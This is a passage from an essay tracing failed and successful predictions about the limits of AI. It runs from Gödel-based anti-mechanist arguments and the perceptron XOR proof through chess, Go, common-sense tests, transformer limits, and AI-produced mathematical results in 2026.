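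The usual objection to Lucas, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel proved only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. A person has an advantage only if they also know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if our minds are such systems, we cannot prove ours either. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes it as a core objection that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

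People have good reason to be uncertain whether their own reasoning is consistent. Lucas himself mentioned that naive set theory, which seemed like common sense, turned out to contain contradictions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives the example of Alfred Kempe, whose 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map contained an error that nobody exposed for 11 years. Lucas replied that such inconsistencies are mistakes, not policies. An inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people refuse to assert just anything and give up a contradiction when they notice it. That is a fair description of people, but it does not rule out a contradiction that nobody has noticed.

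The philosopher Panu Raatikainen, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, thinks this dispute about human consistency misses the main difficulty. Lucas claimed that a mind can outdo *any* consistent machine, so he must be able to tell whether any given system is consistent. Goldbach's conjecture shows how much this requires. It says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and it can be added as an axiom to a weak system of arithmetic. If the conjecture is false, the system can prove that some even number is a counterexample, which contradicts the axiom. The new system is therefore consistent exactly if the conjecture is true. A person who could always recognize consistency could settle the conjecture this way, but mathematicians have worked on it for centuries without settling it.

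The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and tried to repair it in 1994. In the new version, he supposes that a formal system F captures all his reasoning. He knows that he is sound, meaning that he proves only truths, so F must be sound. F′, which adds to F the assumption that F captures all his reasoning, must then be sound too. He can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove it, although F′ is supposed to capture everything he can work out under that assumption. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no formal system captures all his reasoning.

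This version of Penrose's argument does not require anyone to judge whether a complicated system is consistent, but it still requires Penrose to know that his own reasoning is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself. If so, the contradiction is no reason to reject the idea that Penrose's mind is a machine. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors and that only their "unassailable" conclusions count, but critics found this category too vague.

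Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He believed the first but knew that his theorems had not proved it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, there is wide consensus that the arguments of Lucas and Penrose fail. More radically, *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that standard arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense that matters, although it cannot prove the stronger sentence Gödel used. The usual objection to Lucas and Penrose doesn't depend on this being right.

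Minds may still differ from computers in some way, even though Lucas failed to prove it. But engineers would have learned very little from his argument even if it had succeeded. Lucas granted that a machine could reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behavior and could outdo people in nearly every respect. He also allowed that a very complex system might one day answer the Gödel question correctly. He would then say it was no longer a machine "within the meaning of the act", so nothing anyone builds could prove him wrong.

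### What a perceptron cannot compute

A more modest theorem, about one simple kind of machine, has held up. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the *perceptron*, a device that learns to recognize patterns. It multiplies each piece of evidence by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert set out to prove what such devices can and cannot do.

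The simplest example of a limit is *exclusive or*, or XOR, which means "one or the other but not both". A unit receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and should answer 1 only if exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The unit answers 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than θ, so each of the four possible cases sets a condition:

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct answer | Condition |
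|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. By the first condition, θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least θ. Therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights will work, however long the unit trains, because if either input alone switches the unit on, both together will too.

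Minsky and Papert applied the same reasoning to a more interesting problem, deciding whether a drawing is all in one piece. They considered perceptrons whose detectors each cover only a small part of the picture. They drew a long figure in two pieces, each end of which could take two forms. Changing either end made the figure a single piece, but changing both left it in two pieces again. Because no detector covered both ends, the effects of the two changes on the perceptron's total add together. If either change alone raises the total enough for a yes, both together raise it even more, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as one piece.

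*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes a network that solves XOR with one extra unit, a *hidden unit* between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives both inputs with weights of 1 and the hidden unit's output with a weight of −2. With one input on, its total is 1, so it outputs 1. With both on, its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it outputs 0. With neither on, its total is also 0, and it outputs 0.

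As Rumelhart and his coauthors pointed out, Minsky and Papert themselves noted in the 1969 book that a network with enough hidden units can represent any such pattern of answers. But nobody had a good way for a network to learn the right weights for the hidden units. In their last chapter, they gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to many layers would be sterile, and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

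The judgment was wrong. The 1985 paper presented a learning method, now called *backpropagation*, that others had also found independently. The network computes an answer and compares it with the correct one. It then works backward from the output, assigning each hidden unit a share of the error according to the strength of its connections to later units. Finally, it changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. The method requires each unit to respond smoothly instead of switching on suddenly at a threshold, so that a small change in a weight makes a small difference to the answer.

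Many people had feared that networks trained in this way would get stuck with weights that were far from the best but that no small change could improve. This was seldom a serious problem in the experiments. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) wrote in a shorter paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, that the ability to create useful new features set the method apart from the perceptron's. Today's language models are many-layered networks trained by backpropagation.

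The 1969 theorem about single-layer perceptrons still holds, but the forecast about larger networks did not follow from it. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this reading took hold because it suited the increasingly dominant group in AI, researchers who wrote programs with explicit symbols and rules.

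Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted that there was some hostility behind *Perceptrons*, and that the book had wrongly suggested that single-layer perceptrons were the heart of the neural network approach. But he said it proved much less than its readers thought, and that more than half of it was about what perceptrons *can* do. He was not very impressed by the new networks either, one of which had needed 2,232 training steps to learn XOR. He also recalled that even after he and Minsky had each worked on perceptrons for years, they sometimes needed years more to prove a hunch or discover that it was wrong. If two experts had such trouble with one of the simplest learning machines, confident intuitions about the limits of more complicated ones deserve little weight.

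### Dreyfus on relevance, skill and chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI programs built from explicit symbols and rules. He began in 1965 with *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, and developed the criticism in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

Dreyfus's best argument concerned relevance. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its past races and its jockey. But occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarreled with the owner. A programmer cannot list every fact that might matter, and a program that checked them all would never finish. The programmer can add rules for deciding what is relevant, but those rules have exceptions too, so the program needs more rules for applying them. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they are already in a situation,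 with a body and things they care about, so some features stand out as important and people don't have to start from neutral facts.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, also proposed that beginners follow rules, while experts see what to do rather than following rules faster. They asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to add up numbers that he heard at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence that he did not choose his moves by conscious calculation, though his brain may have calculated unconsciously.

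Turing anticipated part of this argument in 1950. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. But he distinguished such rules, which a person can consciously follow, from the laws of nature that govern a body. Something can obey laws without consulting a rulebook. For example, a trained network's weights determine what it does, although nobody wrote a rule for each case.

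Dreyfus's remarks on chess are the most often misreported part of his work. He wrote in 1965 that no program could yet play even amateur chess, mocking a forecast that a computer would soon be world champion. He was describing the programs of the time, but many readers took him to mean that no computer would ever play well. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play MacHack, a program Richard Greenblatt had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and AI researchers were delighted when it won.

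The game showed that the 1965 report was out of date, not that it had been false when Dreyfus wrote it. But he had also argued that strong players focus on the promising part of the board instead of examining thousands of moves, and that programs would struggle without this ability. Later chess programs were strong evidence against the second claim.

Dreyfus's wider critique held up better, at least as a criticism of rule-based programs. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering everyday knowledge by hand. After decades and millions of entries, it still had nothing like general common sense. The systems that did make progress learned from examples, as neural networks do, and Dreyfus had considered neural networks more promising than rules. But he doubted that even they would generalize as people do unless they shared human needs and a roughly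 human body. Language models have neither, yet they usually pick out what is relevant in an everyday question, so this part of his critique has held up much less well.

### Hofstadter and Deep Blue

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that could only play chess would be able to beat everyone at it. He thought a program with general intelligence might, but if someone asked it for a game, it might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

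Hofstadter called this speculation, but he had some evidence for it. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that chess masters do not look much further ahead than weaker players. Masters see the board in meaningful groups of pieces and hardly notice bad moves. If the best chess requires this kind of perception, and the perception draws on the same abilities as the rest of human thought, a world-class program would need those abilities too.

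IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in February 1996. Kasparov lost the first game but won the match by 4 points to 2. In May 1997 he played an improved version in New York and lost by 3½ to 2½, resigning the last game after only 19 moves.

Deep Blue won mainly by searching. Its special-purpose chips could examine about 200 million positions a second. For each possible move, it examined Kasparov's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, assuming each side would choose its best move. Where it stopped looking ahead, it scored the position with a formula that used thousands of features, such as king safety. Strong players helped the engineers adjust the formula and prepare the openings. Deep Blue could not talk about poetry, and it would have needed new hardware and software to play checkers.

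After Deep Blue won the first game in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He had said in advance what would prove him wrong, and he conceded when it happened, although some people see such remarks as examples of the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

His prediction assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the best human player, but Deep Blue did it without general intelligence. Its win therefore gave little reason to think that machines were close to thinking like people in other respects, though it was good evidence that a machine can do something very hard for humans by a method that humans could never use.

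The link between chess skill and general intelligence had seemed plausible because it holds for people. Everyone who plays chess well can also hold a conversation, find the way home and learn a new game. Turing had accused his critics of generalizing from the few machines they knew, and those who expected a chess-champion machine to have general intelligence made a similar mistake by generalizing from human players. Descartes would probably not have made it, since he did not think a clock's skill at keeping time showed that it could reason.

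## Go, common sense and composition, 1997 to 2022

Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching, and almost at once people pointed to a game in which that method would fail.

### A hundred years for Go

In July 1997, two months after the match, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of Go: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go." He said it could take even longer, and he thought a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months.

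Go players take turns placing identical stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to enclose territory and surround each other's stones. A Go player has about 200 legal moves on an average turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.6 billion positions (200⁴) in Go and 1.5 million (35⁴) in chess. Even a Go program that skipped most of the bad moves would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead at Deep Blue's speed.

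The other problem was judging the positions at the end of the search, and a faster computer would not have solved it. A chess program can roughly estimate who is winning by counting pieces. In Go, a single stone can lead to the capture of a large group that looked safe, and experts judge such groups by recognizing patterns they have learned over many years. David Fotland, an engineer who wrote one of the best programs of the time, gave it about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas by hand. It was still among the programs that Hut thought a beginner could soon beat.

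Most of this reasoning was correct. Fotland called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go", and no program has ever beaten a champion that way. The mistake was to expect that programmers would have to write down what experts see, since a neural network can learn it from examples.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that used two kinds of network. A policy network picked out promising moves, so the program could ignore most of the 200 available. A value network estimated who was winning, so the program did not need a formula for counting stones. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) explains that AlphaGo first learned from games between people and then improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself.

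AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. This was less than nineteen years after Hut said it may take a century. He had hedged, and programs had improved a great deal since then, but people who knew about those improvements also guessed wrong. Silver and colleagues wrote that a win over a professional had seemed at least ten years away.

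The 1997 article also predicted that a computer champion would be a sign of AI "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". This repeated Hofstadter's mistake about chess, because AlphaGo could do nothing except play Go. But unlike Deep Blue's hardware, its method could be used for other games. A successor called AlphaZero started with only the rules of Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and within hours taught itself to play chess better than the best specialized programs.

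AlphaGo was also a harder test of Lovelace's remark about originality than Samuel's checkers program had been. In the second game against Lee, it played a move 37 that professional commentators first took for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. Nobody had told AlphaGo to play that move, and few human experts would have chosen it. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, still thinks true invention requires more, such as inventing a game as deep as Go.

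The best Go programs are now much stronger than any person, but they have had odd weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by slowly encircling its stones, a tactic that another program had found. Lee has retired from professional play. In March 2026 he demonstrated a Go-playing AI in the hotel where he had lost to AlphaGo and told reporters that an era of collaboration had begun, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*.

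### The trophy and the suitcase

Few people are good at Go, so a machine that plays it well may still lack abilities that everybody has. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of ordinary common sense, the Winograd Schema Challenge. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. Levesque's own best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" obviously refers to the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

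Grammar does not help, because the two sentences have the same grammar. A reader seems to need to know that a thing does not fit when it is too big or its container is too small. The examiners used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so that simple tricks would fail. For instance, a program that always picks the nearest noun gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50 percent on average. People score about 95 percent.

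The rules also excluded sentences with other giveaways. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were carcinogenic" is too easy because women cannot be carcinogenic. A sentence saying that a racecar passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast is also too easy, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports how programs did on the challenge. Six programs entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best got 58 percent of a preliminary set of pronoun problems right. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his coauthors reached 72.5 percent on the standard collection with a language model they had trained further on similar problems. By November another team had reached 90.1 percent.

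Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, concluded after this defeat that the challenge had been easy for people and easy to score but had not measured common sense. For one thing, 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection had giveaways after all. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. When other researchers graded the answers more strictly and corrected for such clues and for what the models might have picked up from their training text, scores dropped significantly.

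The test was also narrow. Its sentences hardly touched on ethics, on crafts such as knitting, or on what people know about each other's beliefs. A program had to choose between two answers and never had to explain its choice. Kocijan and colleagues admit they had assumed that a machine would need common sense to do what people do with common sense.

Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011, eight years before any program did well, that the challenge would produce clever tricks "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever", so the objection was not invented to explain away the programs' later success. The designers had once thought that a program scoring close to 100 percent could claim human-level ability. They changed their minds, but they gave specific evidence for doing so.

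They also proposed harder tests, such as reading a long document and answering free-form questions about it, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely. The 2022 paper's criticism that models often give nonsensical answers is much less true now than it was then. But a written test still cannot show whether a machine could use what it knows about trophies and suitcases to pack a suitcase.

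### Networks that could jump but not jump twice

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave a more general reason to doubt neural networks. They observed that human thought is *systematic*, meaning that some abilities always come with others. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". This is easy to explain if the mind stores "John", "loves" and "the girl" as separate symbols and combines them by rules, because the same symbols and rules produce both sentences.

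They argued that a neural network has no such guarantee, because someone could train it to respond correctly to one sentence and not the other. They allowed that a network might run a program that uses symbols and rules, much as transistors do, but then the program would explain the systematic behavior and the network would only be the hardware.

This was an argument about what could explain the human mind. Many people also took it as a prediction that networks would fail to combine words properly. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested that prediction in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). They invented a small language of commands called SCAN, in which "jump twice and run", for example, means JUMP JUMP RUN. They trained a network on some of the commands and their meanings, then tested it on the rest.

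When the researchers picked the training commands at random, the networks were almost perfect. But when a network learned "jump" only by itself, while seeing other verbs in many combinations, it usually could not carry out commands such as "jump twice". A child who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" can do this easily. Networks also did badly on commands that required more actions than any in their training. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports a later comparison in which the network scored 100 percent on the random test and 12.5 percent where it had to work out a general rule.

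Lake and Baroni wrote that a person who learns a new adjective, "daxy", can immediately use it in any number of sentences, and that this was "still beyond the grasp" of the best networks. They hoped that better networks would manage it. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) soon reported that well-tuned networks with a slightly different design could generalize to some degree on SCAN. Other networks did even better but made unsystematic mistakes, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), so they had not really learned the rules.

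Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, then showed that the training had been a large part of the problem. They trained a standard kind of network on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own made-up language, a few examples to learn from and new commands to interpret. Because the words meant something different in each puzzle, memorizing them was useless, and the network improved only by learning how to combine whatever words it was given. ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?* gives the example of a network that has already learned "twice" and can interpret "to tiktok twice" as soon as it learns the verb "to tiktok".

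The researchers compared seven models with people on such puzzles. Models that used symbols and rules were perfectly systematic but too rigid to match people, who also guess and make characteristic mistakes. Ordinary networks were flexible but unsystematic. Only the specially trained network was both systematic and flexible, and it did about as well as people. Devitt, writing for New York University at the time, reported that GPT-4 did worse on the task.

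Lake and Baroni's result refutes the prediction that a neural network cannot combine words systematically. It answers the original argument less completely, because Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why *every* human mind is systematic, and this network became systematic only because Lake and Baroni trained it to be. Perhaps children also become systematic through practice, but the experiment does not show that they do.

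Large language models mostly acquired the ability without training on special puzzles. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers told GPT-3 that a "Burringo" is a car with very fast acceleration, and it wrote a sensible sentence about a father who drives one to work. GPT-4's poor result in 2023 shows that such models were still unreliable on unfamiliar puzzles. Today's models handle made-up verbs and adjectives easily, so the "daxy" example no longer distinguishes people from machines. Their success doesn't show whether they use something like symbols and rules inside the network.

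### The octopus and the table

A network could combine words perfectly without understanding what they refer to. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They distinguished *form*, the marks or sounds that make up words, from *meaning*, the relation between those words and what a speaker uses them to communicate, which is nearly always about something outside language. In their account, understanding an expression means working out what the speaker intended by it. They argued that because text contains only form, a system cannot learn that relation from any amount of it.

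In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus can manage small talk. When A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for B's opinion, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say this when A mentioned ropes and nails. A supplies the meaning herself when she reads the reply. Bender and Koller thought that the octopus would be exposed when A was attacked by a bear and asked how to defend herself with some sticks. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they tried a similar plea on it.

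Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar prediction in a 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. His example was that if he puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, because everyone knows it, and that even a "GPT 5000" trained on text would never learn it.

Both predictions failed quickly. By 2023 language models answered LeCun's question easily, and today's models also give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A model could have read the answer in the transcript of LeCun's interview, which explains what happens to the object. But models can also handle variations, such as a ball that may roll off or a tablecloth that someone jerks away. LeCun was probably right that few people had ever written the fact down, but he overlooked how much a model can infer from millions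 of passages about trays, carts and spilled coffee, whose writers take the fact for granted.

The octopus had overheard only two people, who had perhaps never discussed bears, whereas language models have read a great deal of advice about them. But Bender and Koller meant their argument to hold even for vast amounts of text. They also imagined training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, without showing it what any of them does, and then asking it to run one. They conceded that real code often includes tests that state the correct output for a given input, and that a system might learn from these, but they thought its developers would have to equip it to interpret them. Language models have since learned, without being equipped in this way, to predict the output of short programs.

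LeCun had stated the wider view behind his example in the same interview, before the example failed, and he still holds it. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times the roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes in a large model's training text. The comparison is rough, because one moment of vision is much like the next, so most of those bytes add little. People born blind take in far fewer bytes and still learn how objects behave, though they can touch the objects.

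Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes LeCun in 2026 as saying that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He has since founded a company to build systems that learn how the physical world works. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025) describes one such system, Meta's V-JEPA, which learns from ordinary videos and registers something like surprise when an object does something physically impossible. The makers of leading language models have also stopped relying on text alone. Hassabis writes that Google built its Gemini models from the start to handle images, audio and video as well. The success of these newer models is therefore little evidence of how far training on text alone could have gone.

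The same is true of Bender and Koller's claim, which covered only systems trained to predict text. But even a text-only model that passed every test would not refute their claim about meaning, because they accepted the philosopher John Searle's point that a person could answer questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding any Chinese. Good answers alone would not prove understanding, just as Descartes, as Newman reads him, would not accept conversation as proof of thought. Evidence could still refute Bender and Koller's prediction that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

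Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that a model can learn these relations from text. Most people who understand the word "electron" learned about electrons from other people's words and could not point to one. On this view a language model may understand a good deal, though perhaps less about sensory experiences such as the taste of coconut. The two sides disagree about what counts as meaning, and could do so even if they agreed on every answer a model would give.

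## Reasoning and original mathematics, 2023 to 2026

The dispute over meaning could go on even if language models answered every question correctly. In 2023 the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on which answers a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models, can work out in a single pass from input to output.

### What a transformer cannot do in one pass

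A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens at the same time. This parallelism makes transformers fast to train, but a long input gets no more layers than a short one, even if it describes a calculation with many more steps.

Suppose five balls lie under five cups, and someone swaps the cups many times. Following the swaps one by one takes one step per swap. Combining neighboring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, handles 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. But 2,000 swaps need eleven rounds, and the network can't add a layer for the extra round.

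Merrill and Sabharwal showed that one pass of a transformer can compute nothing beyond the reach of a certain kind of circuit. These circuits have a fixed depth, and their units compare a sum with a threshold, as a perceptron does. Most computer scientists believe that such circuits cannot track five cups through a list of any length unless they become impractically large. If so, every transformer has some length beyond which it will get some shuffles wrong in one pass. (For four cups, suitable circuits do exist.)

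The theorem assumes that the model has to answer at once, but a language model writes one token, adds it to its input and runs again. It can write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, called a *chain of thought*, and note where the balls are after each swap, so each run has little to do. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can track the cups through a list of any length if the chain can grow in proportion to the input. With somewhat longer chains, it can solve every problem that computer scientists class as efficiently solvable by an ordinary computer.

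Both this theorem and the one about single-layer perceptrons still hold, but in each case engineers built something the theorem did not cover. The second paper shows only that suitable weights exist. As with hidden units, someone still had to find a way to learn them. For chains of thought, a large part of the solution was to reward models for reasoning that ended in a correct result, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024.

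### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models trained to reason in this way still run into a limit. They tested the models on puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

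The models reliably solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero by about ten disks. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared that size, although they had room for more. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, asked in a headline whether this was a "knockout blow".

Much of the collapse could come from the length of the answer. To move n disks, a player has to move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767, although the rule for choosing the next move is no harder.

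The Apple team asked for the full list of moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and counted an answer as a failure if any move was wrong. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time would solve the puzzle with seven disks (127 moves) in about 88 percent of attempts, with ten disks in about 36 percent, and with fifteen almost never. Its accuracy on each move would be the same at every size, even though a graph of its success rate would look like a breakdown of reasoning.

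The models could write about 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens a move, that is enough to list the 4,095 moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with twelve disks, but not the 8,191 needed for thirteen.

Alex Lawsen made the point about space within days, in a half-joking reply that listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a coauthor. He noted that models sometimes stopped deliberately, writing that the full list would be too long. They could also write a short program to print all the moves for fifteen disks, he added. He also noticed that another puzzle, about pairs of people crossing a river, has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat the team used. The team had counted these impossible cases as failures by the models.

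Lawsen's reply doesn't explain everything, because the moves for ten disks would take only about 10,000 tokens. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models give their moves in installments and found that the models still went wrong at around eight disks. The same models solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues completed a tower of 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They asked a model for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers. The researchers supplied the strategy, but the experiment still shows that language models can carry out long procedures, and that the models of early 2025 mainly had trouble doing so reliably on their own.

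### Forecasts about mathematics

An open mathematical problem is a better test of reasoning than a puzzle, because nobody has published a solution that a model could have memorized. Few experts expected AI to solve a major one soon. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

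In 2025 a panel of experts estimated a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 20 percent chance by 2030. Todd's own estimate was 7 percent by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw what happened, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Most of these forecasts were about timing, so they placed no limit on what AI could eventually do. But some rested on a belief about what models lacked. Todd admits he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

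Models had already begun to do well on the first kind. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with unpublished answers, and the best models solved under 2 percent of them. Todd forecast that the score would reach 32 percent by the end of 2026. It was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

Research problems were harder for AI systems. The First Proof project tested them on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but never posted online. The best system solved six, Castelvecchi (2026) reported that June in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes that four systems together solved seven, for tens to hundreds of dollars a problem.

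### From Erdős to Riemann

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) still reported that no single result was a "world-beating breakthrough". In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a suitable grid, but the model showed that some do. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem.

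Physics World describes another Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years, following Erdős in treating it as a question about probability. A language model took a different approach and found a correct proof less than a page long. Nobody had known how to order the model to do this, so the proof is a strong counterexample to Lovelace's remark as later critics used it.

AI solved its first Millennium problem on September 8, about 28 years before the survey's median. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down. OpenAI published a detailed proof that it can. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents.

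Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on their own proof. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumors spread about where OpenAI's proof had come from, and that the company denied all the allegations. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result.

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. People therefore contributed little to most of these proofs beyond the problem and the existing literature. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

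*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, so the 372 on which it made progress were roughly one in eleven. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for cases that break a rule.

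About 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The check guarantees that the code proves the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

The most striking of the October proofs that Lean checked concerned the Riemann hypothesis. Since 1859, mathematicians had wanted to know where the zeta function equals zero, because these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its center line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. The new proof ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side.

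The October result puts a tighter limit on the error in the standard estimate for the number of primes below x. The error is at most roughly x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis would reduce that limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, the two limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

Leech and colleagues give the model's proof a low mark for originality because, according to its text, it mainly makes two known methods compatible. But making known methods work together is a large part of human mathematics too, and nobody had managed it for this problem in over 150 years.

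### The Riemann hypothesis and the exotic spheres

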